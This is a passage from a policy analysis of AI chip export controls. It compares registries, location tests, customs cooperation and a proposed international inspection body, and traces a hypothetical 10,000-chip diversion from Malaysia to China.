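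The system shows that a government can impose detailed reporting on an industry when most producers are within its borders. The United States has less direct control over AI chips, because Nvidia's suppliers make most of them in Taiwan. But individual chips are easier to track. A magnet may have no serial number and can be hard to trace once it is built into a motor, whereas a server can still be identified after it is resold.

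Tracking hasn't removed the need for informants. Since 1 July 2026, China has offered rewards for tips about illegal exports of strategic minerals, including exports routed through third countries. The scheme accepts anonymous tips but pays only people who give their names, according to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026). It is also more lenient with companies that report their own violations. Xu (2026) reported in *China’s new front in rare earth export violations* that the announcement followed the arrest of two Japanese nationals over alleged smuggling. Officials evidently think some exports escape their records, but there seem to be no public figures for how many.

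Following the material through foreign factories is harder. In October 2025, China announced controls on foreign products containing even trace amounts of Chinese rare earths. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) called them China's strictest yet. Enforcing them would have required foreign manufacturers to tell China who bought their products. China suspended the controls in November during a trade truce with the United States.

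Other countries also have reason to worry about how a government will use such records. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's magnet exports hit record highs* that China exported magnets at record levels in the first half of 2026 but limited sales to the United States and placed new restrictions on Japan. China could have done this with export licences alone, but a list of customers helps a government judge which countries a cut-off would hurt most. Malaysia might fear that the United States could use a US-run chip registry for the same purpose.

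### An international inspection body

An international body could reassure countries that don't want to send their records to Washington. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement and the worldwide registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues want would both need such a body. Governments would report exports and imports, and the body would match the two and send inspectors. A fee on exported chips could cover much of the cost. At $20 a chip, a million exported chips a year would bring in $20 million.

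Inspectors couldn't tell from a gap in the registry which undeclared site to visit. National intelligence agencies might know, but they may refuse to share evidence that would expose their sources. The inspection body could buy its own satellite images and customs data, and ask governments to explain sites with unusual power use. A government with something to hide could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

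A full registry would reveal confidential commercial information, such as which companies were buying the most computing power, and inspectors might see a rival country's equipment. Nuclear inspections face a similar problem, so the Additional Protocol lets a country cover sensitive equipment or restrict where inspectors go, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to answer. A chip inspector needs to see very little, because a chip's identity can be verified without revealing what it is computing.

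The body could also match sales without learning who the buyer is. The buyer and seller would each use a shared secret key to turn a chip's serial number into a code. Matching codes would show that both companies had reported the same chip, and the body would ask for names only when one code was missing. This would protect customer lists, but two companies working together could still submit matching reports of a false sale.

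The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. A chip inspection body would have the same difficulty if it depended on the council. Countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking tools could instead agree in advance to stop supplying any member that blocked an inspection. That would be a serious penalty for Malaysia. It would hurt China less, because China already can't buy the best chips freely and is making more of its own. It would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips.

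**China's reasons to join or refuse.** China would have little reason to join a body whose main job was to keep chips out of China. It might also suspect inspectors of gathering intelligence for the United States, and its regulator has already accused Nvidia of possible backdoors. China would have more reason to join if membership brought lawful access to better chips and if the same inspectors visited American data centres. But the United States imposed its controls to deny China those chips, so the offer most likely to attract China would undo much of the policy. China will probably become less interested in such an offer as its own chip production grows.

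A body that aimed only to catch smuggling wouldn't need China as a member. If Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and other countries on the route all reported their transfers, the body could see where chips dropped out of the records. It would be closer to a shared customs system than to an IAEA for chips. It could not limit how much computing power China has, and it would miss chips that China makes itself. Taiwan's participation would need special arrangements because most governments don't recognise it as a state.

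### Following one shipment of 10,000 chips

Suppose that on 1 March a Taiwanese server maker ships 1,250 servers containing 10,000 AI chips, worth $500 million at $50,000 a chip. A distributor in Singapore resells them to a data-centre company in Malaysia, which receives them on 15 March. On 20 April that company secretly sends 6,000 of the chips to China, labelled as computer parts.

Part of this has happened before, in the $120 million case that Grunewald and Fist describe. A broker kept the chips in rented space at a Malaysian data centre for a few weeks to fool any Nvidia staff who came to inspect them. The chips then went to China. In the imagined case, an inspector who visited in early April would find all 10,000 chips.

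Under the November rule, the seller would need a licence, so BIS would learn who the intended buyer was before the chips left Taiwan. The table shows what each arrangement would add, assuming monthly location tests, a US buyer list that Malaysian customs could use, and an international body that receives reports every three months.

| Arrangement | When it knows who holds the chips | When it could learn that 6,000 have gone | Likely next step |
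|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, with the CNAS draft notice | By 30 April, with serial numbers | At its next visit, which might be months away | A US investigation |
| Duties on sellers and data centres | By 31 March, from the first location test | About 30 April, when 6,000 chips miss the next test | The seller demands an explanation and stops further sales |
| Cooperation with Malaysia | About 15 March, when the servers arrive | On 20 April, if officers open the crates | Customs seizes the servers |
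| An international body | In April or later, after governments report | At its first inspection, perhaps in June | A report to member governments |

The notice might reach BIS ten days after the chips left Malaysia. If owners had exactly one month to report, both sales would be on file by 15 April, five days before the chips moved. BIS would still need someone in Malaysia to act on the information.

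With 60% of the chips missing, an international inspector who checked five at random against the company's list would have about a 99% chance of finding a gap. But waiting for the reports and arranging the visit would take time, and by June the chips could have been running in China for weeks.

Malaysian customs is the only authority in the table that could stop the crates at the border, but it would have to find them among thousands of others. Daily location tests could help, because the seller would know by 21 April that 6,000 chips had stopped responding. If the seller had to alert Malaysian customs as well as BIS, officers could search outgoing cargo from that company's address. Chips sent by air would probably be gone already, but a sea container might still be in port.
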